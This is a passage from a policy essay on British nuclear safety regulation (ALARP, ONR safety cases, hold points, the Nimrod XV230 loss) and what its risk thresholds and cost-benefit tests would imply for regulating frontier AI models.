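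If the same accident would kill 10,000 people, the measure averts 22.5 deaths, a benefit valued at £45m. The operator then has to pay the £2m whatever factor is used.

With 20 deaths, the measure is not compulsory unless V is above £4.4m. That result depends more on the accident's other damage, because ONR usually expects the calculation to include clean-up and other economic harm outside the site. The 20 deaths together count as £40m, and another £49m of damage would be enough to make the measure compulsory at a factor of 10. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which would reduce the benefit in later years.

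With 10,000 deaths, though, the cost calculation hardly matters. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is ten times ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more, so the plant's risk is already unacceptable. The measure would reduce it exactly to the limit. But the limit applies to all such accidents at the site combined, so the risk of any other would push the total over it, and the operator would probably have to do more than spend the £2m.

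The accident with 20 deaths is too small for that limit to apply, but the limit on individual risk still could. If it were a radiation accident, a worker certain to be among the dead would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the upper limit for individuals. ONR does not let operators use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to reject established good practice unless the alternative is at least as good. Operators also cannot reject a measure on the grounds that they cannot afford it. For most decisions ONR expects no calculation, because good practice already shows what is reasonable.

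The gross disproportion test is in dispute. The Supreme Court examined it in 2011, and *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) describes criticism in that case that the test was a gloss the statute did not justify. A 2025 review of nuclear regulation proposed replacing it. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government instead intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and that it asked an expert panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies the three bands. A country that copied the British approach for AI now would be adopting a test that Britain is revising.

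### The same sums for AI

Britain has already extended ALARP to one new technology, spaceflight. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, licence applicants must follow recognised good practice and consider further precautions. The regulator compares their estimates of individual and societal risk with the framework.

In some uses of AI, the setting limits the possible harm and a simple device can make that harm less likely. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, wrote a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. Based on experience of such ponds, they estimated that a collision would cause a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts. They did not think it feasible yet to base a safety claim on the machine-learning parts, so one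 of their designs surrounds the robot with whiskers that cut the power to its propellers on contact. The robot then can't steer around the obstacle, but the reliability of the whiskers is easy to estimate.

Nothing comparable surrounds a general-purpose model that millions of people can use. In an invented example, such a model might help somebody carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. At £2m per death, the loss would be £20bn. The developer could spend £20m a year on a safeguard that would cut the chance of the attack by 90%.

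If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the safeguard is worth £18m a year. It costs only slightly more than that, so the developer has to pay for it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the safeguard is worth £18,000 a year, and even a factor of 10 would justify spending only £180,000. The higher chance is also a hundred times ONR's limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths, while the lower one is well within the tolerable band. An estimate uncertain by a factor of a thousand therefore supports opposite decisions on both spending and tolerability.

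The developer could average the two estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. At a factor of 10, it would have to buy the safeguard if the higher figure had at least an 11% chance of being right. This is sound decision theory, but the dispute is then about the weights. A developer who puts that chance at 5% and a critic who puts it at 20% will reach opposite conclusions, and tests of the model can't settle the matter because they don't measure how many people will attempt an attack.

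The burden of proof offers a better solution. Under *Edwards*, the owner must prove gross disproportion, and a developer that cannot rule out 1 in 1,000 has not proved it. Taken to the extreme, this would oblige developers to guard against anything a critic could imagine, so the duty needs a limit. ONR's guidance limits it to reasonably foreseeable risks. An attack would surely count if it has a plausible route and the model has shown the relevant skill. It is much harder to say whether a kind of harm that has never happened, from a system unlike any before it, is foreseeable.

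ONR also tells inspectors that they may concentrate on the hazard when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For AI, that would mean asking how much harm a model could do and how many independent barriers guard against that harm, and giving less weight to any estimate of how often those barriers will fail.

### When the loss has no ceiling

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Eight billion deaths at £2m each come to £16,000 trillion. Cutting the chance of this by one in a billion would be worth £16m, and a factor of 10 would justify spending £160m. The formula would therefore require developers to spend large sums on safeguards whose effect is too small for any evidence to confirm.

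If the loss also includes all the people who would otherwise have been born, it may have no upper bound. Any reduction in probability then justifies any cost, and the formula cannot rank two safeguards because both have infinite value. Nor can it settle whether to build the model. Building it carries an infinite expected loss, but so does not building it if there is any chance that the model would prevent some other unlimited catastrophe.

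Expected loss is hard to estimate even when the possible losses are finite. If accidents ten times as large are only three times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected loss than the step below it. The total then depends mainly on the largest accidents, for which there is the least evidence.

Numerical limits avoid the infinite sums, but nuclear limits were not designed for harm on this scale. ONR has a single limit for all accidents that kill 100 or more people, which is workable for a reactor because the amount of radioactive material inside limits the worst possible release. Applied literally to AI, it would let inspectors disregard the risk of human extinction once it fell below 1 in 10,000,000 a year, even though a risk at that threshold equates to an average of 800 deaths a year.

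Another of ONR's rules suits the problem better. In the 2026 draft, ONR expects operators to show that they have practically eliminated any sequence of events that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. Either the sequence must be physically impossible, or the design must make it extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence. An AI developer could try to meet the equivalent of the first condition by showing that its model lacks the ability to cause the catastrophe. Developers could not yet meet the second, which requires both a very low frequency and good evidence for it.

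### Other places to draw the line

A fixed risk threshold is simpler than ALARP. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes the one ONR uses for the population near a proposed reactor. A formula weights the people living within 30 km by how close they are, and a site passes only if every result is below one. The law firm criticises the test but concedes that it gives developers clarity. However, a developer just inside a threshold has no reason to make even a cheap improvement. ALARP has the opposite weakness, since it can permit a very high risk if nothing affordable would reduce it, so Britain uses limits and ALARP together. For AI, a fixed threshold also fails, as the cost formula does, if the risk estimate spans a factor of a thousand.

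AI companies have mostly avoided the problem by using capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (draft AI laws contain similar definitions). It set two levels of capability in each area. In biology, a model reached the High level if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI would release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model could reach the higher level, Critical, by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

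A company can test whether a model has crossed a threshold like this without knowing how many terrorists there are. But the threshold only determines when safeguards become necessary, and the framework set no numerical standard for whether they are sufficient. OpenAI also set thresholds only for measurable dangers. Unmeasurable ones could still go on a list for research, with lighter duties. This is nearly the opposite of ONR's practice of giving a hazard more attention when its risk is poorly understood.

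A regulator might instead ask that a new system be no worse than existing ones. Nobody then has to estimate absolute probabilities, but the approach works only where existing systems have a long record that the public accepts, which frontier models lack. ONR allows something similar when a company builds several reactors to one design. If the overall risks are low, an earlier plant can serve as the template for the next, although the operator must take account of what it has learned since. Comparing each system with the last can also let risk build up. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is 2.6 times as risky as the original. OpenAI's framework guarded against this by comparing the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021, so a company could not justify a dangerous model by comparing it with the previous one.

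Capability thresholds are the most usable of these for deciding when a frontier AI developer must produce a full safety case. They can't replace a judgement about the remaining risk, but ALARP can help with that judgement even without reliable numbers. A regulator can ask what more the developer could do to reduce the risk and why it hasn't, and many of the answers will not depend on whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

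### Who should choose the level

The argument for letting ministers decide is that the choice is political. Tolerability depends on what society gets in return for the risk, and ONR says it has no authority to weigh matters such as national defence, decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". Ministers do have that authority, and voters can remove them. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerability. But ministers also want growth and new technology, and before Piper Alpha the department that promoted North Sea oil was also in charge of its safety. Ministers can also be slow. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that official clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

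Regulators have the technical knowledge to set limits, and they can apply one standard to every company for decades. HSE based its limits on actual industrial risks and consulted the public on extending them, with generally favourable results. One objection is that the public blames regulators for accidents but seldom for delaying a useful technology, which encourages caution (the complaint that ALARP is over-applied rests partly on this). An AI regulator would also have no industrial record on which to base its limits.

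Developers understand their own systems best and can revise a threshold within weeks of discovering a new capability. ONR's draft gives operators some freedom to set their own standards by letting them choose measures of risk that can differ from the regulator's. OpenAI's framework went much further. An internal safety group recommended safeguards, company leaders could approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the decision. Everyone involved worked for or governed the company that would profit from the release, while most of the people exposed to the risk were outside the company.

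The strongest arguments on each side concern different decisions, so those decisions can be divided. Ministers, with Parliament's approval, could set the limit on catastrophic harm, because the whole population would bear the risk. The regulator could translate the limit into tests and decide what evidence meets them, and developers could choose the safeguards and the measures they use internally. In Britain, the courts would still make the final decision on whether a company had done everything reasonably practicable.

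## What the regulator has to assess

Before a company can run a reactor in Britain, inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) have to decide whether its safety case is good enough. They assess the case in stages over many years, examining only part of it at each stage.

### One application, step by step

When a company wants to build a reactor of a design that already runs abroad, ONR makes only some of the decisions. Ministers must find that the technology does more good than harm, the plant needs planning approval, and an environmental regulator must permit its discharges. The designer can also ask for a generic design assessment, in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine the reactor before anyone has committed to a site. This assessment is voluntary and can take up to four years, according to the interim report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a panel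 that the prime minister commissioned to review nuclear regulation.

The company also needs a nuclear site licence, which makes it the licensee and puts the legal responsibility for nuclear safety on it. The standard licence has 36 conditions. As Brookes-Mann (2017), in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, notes, they range from marking the site boundary to disposing of nuclear waste. Most of them require "adequate arrangements" for something and leave the details to the licensee. These are the ones that bear most directly on the safety case:

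| Condition | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|
| 13 | Set up a nuclear safety committee, and tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice |
| 14 | Have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases |
| 15 | Review and reassess its safety cases periodically |
| 19 and 21 | Divide construction and commissioning into stages where appropriate, and wait for ONR's consent between stages if ONR says so |
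| 22 | Control changes to existing plant according to their importance to safety |
| 23 | Identify the operating limits that the safety case makes necessary, and keep to them |
| 36 | Keep enough money and staff to operate safely, and control changes to its organisation |

ONR can grant the licence before all these arrangements are in place. The reactor is not finished at that point, so the licensee writes a series of safety cases, for instance before construction, before operation and before decommissioning.

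The licensee has to review each safety case itself before ONR does. Most operators use what the industry calls three lines of defence. The first is the staff who run the plant. The second is a separate internal team that checks their work and reports directly to top management. The third is a group of outside experts whom the company appoints, such as the members of its nuclear safety committee, who check the work again. Several groups of competent people should therefore have removed most of the errors before an inspector receives the case.

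ONR's specialist inspectors, in fields such as control systems, structures and human error, check a sample of the safety case. Suppose a case has 400 argument steps and they pick 40 at random. If one step is wrong, they have a 10% chance of looking at it. If 20 are wrong, they have a nearly 90% chance of looking at one or more. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose careless work than a single mistake. Inspectors improve their chances by choosing the steps that matter most for safety and by looking further when they find a fault.

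Inspectors compare what they read with the Safety Assessment Principles, which the regulator first issued in 1979. The principles state what a good case should achieve, and more detailed technical guides support them. ONR writes the principles and the guides for its inspectors, but companies use them too. Brookes-Mann, a safety consultant, compares relying on the technical guides to preparing for an exam with the mark scheme. He found that newer licensees were more likely to rely on the guides because they had no earlier cases of their own to learn from, and he suggested that the industry needed an approved code of practice.

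Inspectors put their doubts to the company in writing. In a design assessment, they start with queries, which are requests for information. They raise an observation when the design or the safety case may fall short and needs more work, and an issue when a problem is serious enough to stop ONR from confirming the design.

A hold point is a stage that the licensee may not pass without ONR's consent. ONR might set one before the first concrete is poured for a building that matters to nuclear safety, and others before fuel arrives and before the reactor first starts up. At each one, inspectors only have to decide whether the evidence supports the next step, so nobody has to prove at the start how a plant will perform in its fortieth year. But a company that has spent billions by the last hold point will press much harder for consent than it did at the first, which is a good reason to settle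 disputes about the design early.

Once the reactor is running, ONR makes planned and unannounced visits to check compliance with the licence conditions. Inspectors read records, watch people work, question staff and managers, and test whether the measures described in the safety case exist. They rate each inspection and publish summaries. ONR can shut down an operation that poses an unacceptable risk. The licensee must update the case after any significant change, and must usually review all of it every ten years. Some routine events, such as restarting a reactor after refuelling, can need their own safety case and permission.

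### Six judgements

The hardest judgement is whether the company has identified all the hazards, because inspectors can't find a missing one by sampling the file. They have to judge this indirectly, by asking how the company searched for hazards, who took part, and whether accidents at similar plants would have appeared in its list.

Inspectors must also decide whether the argument is valid. One of their main findings on the AP1000, an American reactor design, was about joints in the primary circuit, which carries cooling water through the reactor. The designers had argued that a failing joint would leak before it broke, giving operators time to notice and shut down. Brookes-Mann reports that ONR would accept this as an extra precaution, but not as the basis for a major safety argument.

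The regulator has to assess whether the evidence for a calculated risk is sound, as well as whether the risk meets the criteria. For the EPR, the French design now under construction at Hinkley Point, the calculated risk of failure in the control systems met the criteria, but ONR objected that the systems were too complex and not diverse enough. Diversity matters because a single cause can disable similar systems together. In an invented example, two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in a million demands. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about eleven times as often. A calculation can therefore be arithmetically correct and still be poor evidence. Both of ONR's objections were being resolved when Brookes-Mann wrote, and he adds that the problems did not make similar plants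 abroad unsafe. He attributes most such differences between countries to how much risk each one tolerates.

Whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) depends mainly on which options the company rejected and why, so inspectors need to see those options and reasons as well as the chosen design.

The regulator must then check that the operating limits follow from the safety case. If the analysis assumes cooling water no warmer than 25°C but the control-room instructions allow 28°C, the plant may run in conditions the analysis doesn't cover, even if the analysis is otherwise flawless. Errors like this are easy to make because different teams write the analysis and the instructions, often years apart.

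Finally, the regulator has to judge whether the organisation is competent to do what it has promised. At Piper Alpha the permit system looked adequate on paper, but the night shift did not know that a valve was missing. Inspectors learn more about competence from watching a shift handover than from reading the procedure for it. They have to keep checking, because experienced staff leave and owners cut budgets.

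The regulator needs people with very different skills to make the six judgements. ONR employs over 600 people for 36 licensed sites, or about 17 per site, although not all are inspectors. Operators pay about 95% of its costs through fees. The Taskforce warned of a "cliff-edge drop" in ONR's expertise as staff retire, and the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) concedes that pay for specialist regulators has fallen behind the skill their jobs need.

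### What consent means in law

A licensee that passes a hold point without ONR's consent commits an offence. But consent does not certify that the plant is safe or discharge the licensee's duties. If ONR later prosecuted the licensee for failing to reduce a risk, the licensee would still have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. If radiation from the site injured people, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 would make the licensee liable without proof of fault.

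It makes sense for the licensee to remain responsible after ONR gives consent, because the licensee controls the plant every day, while ONR has seen only a sample of the safety case. If consent transferred responsibility, a company would gain by telling inspectors as little as possible and would have less reason to keep looking for faults afterwards.

Offshore law gives the safety case more weight, since the regulator must formally accept it and the operator must then follow it. Under the current British regulations, from 2015, the operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. Australian operators must submit a revised case to the national offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, at least as often, and NOPSEMA can reject it. Neither system has a separate safety licence with dozens of standing conditions, so the accepted case sets many of the requirements that licence conditions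 set at a nuclear site, though the operator remains responsible for safety.

### The complaint about cost and caution

The Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, published its interim report in August 2025, after more than 100 organisations and individuals submitted evidence. It found nuclear regulation generally effective and in some areas world-leading, with a safety record consistently better than that of other high-hazard industries. Its main criticism was that the system is slow and expensive, which it attributed to incentives.

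A company wants its safety case to pass the first time, because rework causes delays that can cost enormous sums. It therefore offers more than the law requires. When an inspector asks for something further, the company seldom objects, since a dispute would take time and might harm its reputation for safety. The extra measures may then enter guidance as good practice, and the next company has to match them. The Taskforce calls this a "ratchet effect" and says that nobody actively decides to raise standards. Any of the hundreds or thousands of regulated decisions in a project can delay the whole project, yet inspectors and companies often consider each decision without regard to the wider cost.

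The final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, followed in November with 47 recommendations. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blamed industry as well as regulators, because companies with little competition have weak incentives to control costs or challenge excessive regulatory demands. It also said that safety cases should go back to being documents for the operator's own use, rather than "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

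In March 2026 the UK government accepted all the recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, if Parliament's timetable allows. It wants safety cases to become short, practical statements that operators write and understand, instead of documents that consultants produce to satisfy inspectors. It also plans to give ONR a legal objective to further growth, climate and security goals, and to create a Nuclear Commission that would settle disputes between regulators. The government criticised one of ONR's targets, a public dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year from a nuclear site, which is less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives from all sources.

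The think tank Policy Exchange welcomed the government's commitment in its *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025). Finnerty, ONR's chief nuclear inspector, was more guarded. He told S&P Global that the review was very clear about refreshing guidance but less definitive elsewhere, and that the new approach to safety cases would need a change of mindset by both regulators and industry. He also defended the generic design assessment as an example of regulators working well together. ONR (2024) had made a related point in a paper on AI before the Taskforce existed, saying that some people have preconceived ideas of what a regulator will accept, which can make their proposals too conservative. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, which government, regulators and industry drew up together, accepts that uncertainty about what the law requires can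 add cost and delay.

Hardly anyone in this exchange denies that there is too much caution, but how much it costs is far less clear. The interim report mentions growing evidence that some countries build nuclear projects for about half as much, but says only that regulation "may" explain a substantial part of the difference, alongside skills and supply chains. The main text of the final report does not cite consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the examples of waste are typical. The ratchet convincingly explains how standards could rise without anyone choosing to raise them, but nobody has measured how much it has raised them.

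The remedies also carry risks. Shorter safety cases could well be safer if operators read them, provided inspectors can still see the underlying analysis. The growth objective is more worrying, because ONR would have to weigh some of the same interests as the department that oversaw offshore safety before Piper Alpha. The government says this is not deregulation and standards will continue to match international norms. Whether it is right will depend on how inspectors respond when a late and expensive project reaches a hold point with a weak safety case.

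### AI inside a nuclear plant

ONR argued in April 2024 that its existing rules already cover AI. The rules set goals and do not depend on the technology, so AI is subject to the same principles as any other equipment. If conventional equipment can control the risk alone, the licensee need only show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm, but a much fuller explanation is needed if the AI itself performs a critical function. At the time, no civil nuclear site had used AI for a critical safety or security function.

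Those rules apply to AI, but an operator may be unable to meet them. ONR had already commissioned Adelard to study this problem, which resulted in ONR's *The impact of AI/ML on nuclear regulation* (2021). Adelard judged the Safety Assessment Principles sound but found that inspectors would need new interpretations of the supporting guidance.

One difficulty is that the principles require a licensee to understand what its safety systems can and cannot do. For an AI system, "understanding" might mean knowing why it took an action, or being able to predict what it will do with a given input. The study concluded that neither was feasible for most commercial AI products.

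Reliability was the other main difficulty. For important software, ONR expects both production excellence, which means following good practice at every step from the specification to the finished system, and independent confidence-building, in which a separate team thoroughly examines the product. With AI, the specification is often incomplete because developers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can fully write down, and in 2021 there were few agreed standards for development. Independent testers cannot cover every possible input, and a system that handles two similar images correctly may fail on one that lies between them. According to the study, even a perfectly reliable system can cause an accident by following its specification exactly in a situation that the specification's writers did not anticipate.

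Five years later, the problem was only partly solved. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also written for ONR, says that hazard analysis is still very difficult when nobody has specified how a system should behave. For systems that keep learning in use, the licensee would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) gives a more hopeful summary of the research. It acknowledges that researchers have not found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but reports signs that a good overall design, with non-AI equipment around the AI, could make some applications safe enough.

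ONR has also tried out its rules in two sandboxes, which are joint exercises with companies before anyone asks for permission. The first, the pilot with the Environment Agency, examined the robotic glovebox and a proposal to predict structural defects from plant data. Participants concluded that a company should compare AI with conventional alternatives and introduce it in phases. Different questions mattered for each proposal, which suggested to them that principles would suit AI better than detailed rules.

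The second sandbox ran for seven months until March 2026 and examined more detailed proposals. In one, AI would sort X-ray images of welds, rejecting those with unacceptable defects and clearing the rest. A radiographer would review all the rejected images but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target was the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. A system can meet that standard by finding 29 defects out of 29, because a system that detects fewer than 90% of defects would find all 29 less than 5% of the time.

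A system can meet the target and still miss serious defects. Suppose that 100 of a project's 10,000 images contain serious defects. A system that finds 90% of them clears the other ten. If the radiographer rechecks 5% of the cleared images, the sample will include an average of 0.5 defective images, so most of the ten will probably get through. Human radiographers miss defects too, and the AI may do no worse on average. But one radiographer may catch what another missed, while every copy of a model is likely to miss the same defects. The safety case would therefore have to rely on other protection against leaks. The developers also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so their tests cannot show how often the system would reject a sound weld.

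Another proposal was to use AI to sort nuclear waste. In the existing process, people inspect the waste and check it with gamma detectors, and no item has gone into the wrong category. The AI detected about 80% of the items it was looking for, and the developers hoped to raise throughput without losing the perfect record. As ONR describes the arrangement, a conventional gamma detector would check only the items that the AI had picked out, so the developers would also have to explain what happens to the items that the AI misses. The authority responsible for decommissioning Britain's old nuclear sites estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400m.

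A third system would analyse video of falling drops of sludge and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. Its preliminary target was to assess two out of every three drops correctly. That would be far too low for a shutdown system, but here a qualified person makes the decision, and ONR can accept a component with modest accuracy if the whole system is safe without relying on it.

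ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals could not fit the existing rules. It stresses that this is not a formal position, that it had limited information, and that a separate team would judge any real application. Yet the same document presents the trials as confirming that Britain's goal-setting framework suits AI and innovation in general. The trials were too narrow to confirm this. Every system was an image classifier or similar tool that had a single task, did not learn while in use, and had other safeguards around it. Nobody submitted a complete safety case, and the developers of the sludge system had not yet collected any training data. The sandbox supports the narrower claim that operators can probably justify AI where its failure does little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about general-purpose models.

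The trials did expose a shortage of skills. Nuclear operators may buy AI from contractors, but they remain accountable for it, so they need staff who can tell whether a product is good enough. ONR says such knowledge is limited in the nuclear sector, and that suppliers may withhold evidence about their data and models to protect their intellectual property. Adelard warns that ordinary commercial software will increasingly contain code written by language models, so an operator could install AI-written code without deciding to use AI.

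ONR needs the same skills, but its funding rules make them harder to acquire. It can charge operators only for research and training on technologies or activities it already regulates. For anything newer it depends on government money, such as the grant reported in the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. Because competitive grants may not arrive when they are needed, ONR is considering whether industry should pay for future sandboxes. That would be quicker, but it would give the companies that want to use a technology more influence over which technologies their regulator learns about.

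## Whether safety cases have made industries safer

Nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that safety cases reduce accidents. Supporters can point to accident records, though other changes could explain these, and to the many engineers who write safety cases and think well of them. Critics can point to a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, eighteen months after its safety case was finished.

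### What accident records can show

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the evidence for safety cases poor, partly because of a lack of controlled studies. In such a study, a government could require randomly chosen oil platforms to write safety cases and the rest to follow detailed rules, then count accidents for many years. Habli and colleagues add that duplicating the safety work on a system to compare two methods would cost more than managers are likely to approve.

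Britain's offshore industry comes closest to an experiment, because every installation needed an accepted safety case by the end of November 1995. But in the seven years after the Piper Alpha disaster, the government also made riser valves compulsory, moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and issued new fire regulations. A fall in deaths or gas leaks after 1992 could be due to any of these changes, or to managers who acted voluntarily because the disaster had frightened them.

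Disasters are also too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Suppose that under the old rules an accident like Piper Alpha would happen once in 25 years on average. Even if safety cases made no difference, the chance of no such accident in the next 25 years would be 37%. If they halved the rate, the chance would be 61%. Twenty-five years without such an accident would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work.

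Oil and gas leaks are common enough to count, but the count depends on how diligently companies report them. A stricter regulator may receive more reports even as the true number of leaks falls. The number of leaks can also change independently of regulation as platforms age and production declines. HSE's own 1995 evaluation drew on interviews with managers and appeared in the year of the final deadline, too early to show any effect on major accidents.

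Reviews across industries also provide little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues treat a 2017 study by Rinehart as the main work on whether the method is effective. The study collected seven claims, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they allocate responsibility better. Rinehart relied entirely on interviews and published literature, and the literature contained very little systematic evidence. A 2016 review by Sujan and colleagues, funded by the Health Foundation, a British charity, examined what healthcare could learn from other industries. Sujan and colleagues also pointed out the lack of evaluation, so hospitals can use their review to learn how other industries use safety cases, but not to estimate how many patients the method would save.

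*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that two influential proposals for AI safety cases justify the idea by its use in safety-critical industries, and both cite the 2016 review. Wide use shows that regulators and companies find safety cases workable, but it doesn't show that they prevent accidents.

These critics are not hostile to safety cases. Habli and his colleagues work at the University of York, which has produced much safety case research, and they warn that supporters of the method risk "a crisis of legitimacy". They also note that most other safety methods lack this kind of proof. Nobody has run a trial of detailed rules either, so the missing evidence is not a reason to prefer them.

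Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do, since that is easier to observe than a fall in rare accidents. For instance, writing the argument by hand may help engineers understand their system better, in which case software that writes it for them would remove the main benefit. Researchers could also plant known faults in safety cases and measure how many the reviewers find. Methods for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves need similar tests. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, proponents of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or historical study.

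### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel probably overflowed from a tank while the aircraft, XV230, was refuelling in flight. The fuel escaped through a relief valve, ran back along the fuselage and entered a dry bay, a compartment meant to stay free of fuel, beside another tank. There, a duct carrying hot air ignited it. The manufacturers had created the danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting an extra cooling system to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's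 *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, if this account is right, no part of the aircraft failed, because the valve and the duct were both working as designed. Inspectors checking each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the problem. Work on it had already begun when regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. The table compares the result with the facts, as the Military Aviation Authority describes them.

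| Position in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the area | The area had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts at all |
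| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
| No hazard identified from the relief valve close to the dry bay | Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back |

Simple arithmetic was enough to refute the leak figure. If it applied to the whole aircraft, it implied one leak per million flying hours. At that rate, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. Any mechanic who repaired the couplings could have pointed out the error.

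The hazard list included the duct fire as H73. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team then worked through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

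Each check that should have caught these errors failed. The ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, did not read BAE's reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The team was under severe financial pressure, because its parent organisation had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, so they saw the safety case as paperwork. A duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the work was still under way, and he thought this should have been a "wake up call".

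Critics often cite the Nimrod accident as evidence against safety cases. Haddon-Cave's review of the accident did find that safety cases had come to give people a false sense of security, but it also concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* reports only part of this, that the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The arrangements that preceded safety cases had missed the same design flaws for decades. The accident shows that a safety case can fail completely while appearing finished, but not how often that happens.

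The false claim about fire suppression is the best evidence that a bad safety case can be worse than none. The Military Aviation Authority points out that anyone who believed the claim had less reason to think about a fire in that bay. Without a safety case, the risk would have been just as high, but nobody would have read that the bay had equipment to deal with a fire.

### Looking for evidence that a system is safe

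Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general objection in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). She starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so, but if asked how it might crash, the same engineer would look in different places and talk to different people. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely her criticisms match Haddon-Cave's. The assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway is a clear example of the bias.

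*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research finding that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

The usual reply is that authors should search explicitly for defeaters. For the Nimrod, "crews may use the duct in flight" would have been enough, because any pilot could have confirmed it. But people who believe a system is safe may choose weak defeaters they know they can answer. The search is more convincing when it is done by people who get credit for finding faults and lose nothing if the project is late. The evidence that a formal search improves real safety cases is as limited as the evidence that safety cases improve safety.

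Another reply is that detailed rules do not remove confirmation bias. Ladkin (2014), writing to a safety engineers' mailing list in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the bias did not badly affect the engineers who approve designs in American civil aviation. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), from the same mailing list, correctly treats Leveson's objection as a comparison, so she must show that people wrongly conclude that a system is safe more often with a safety case than with a list of required measures. A participant in the discussion also reported from experience that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both approaches, and that assessors judge it in the same way.

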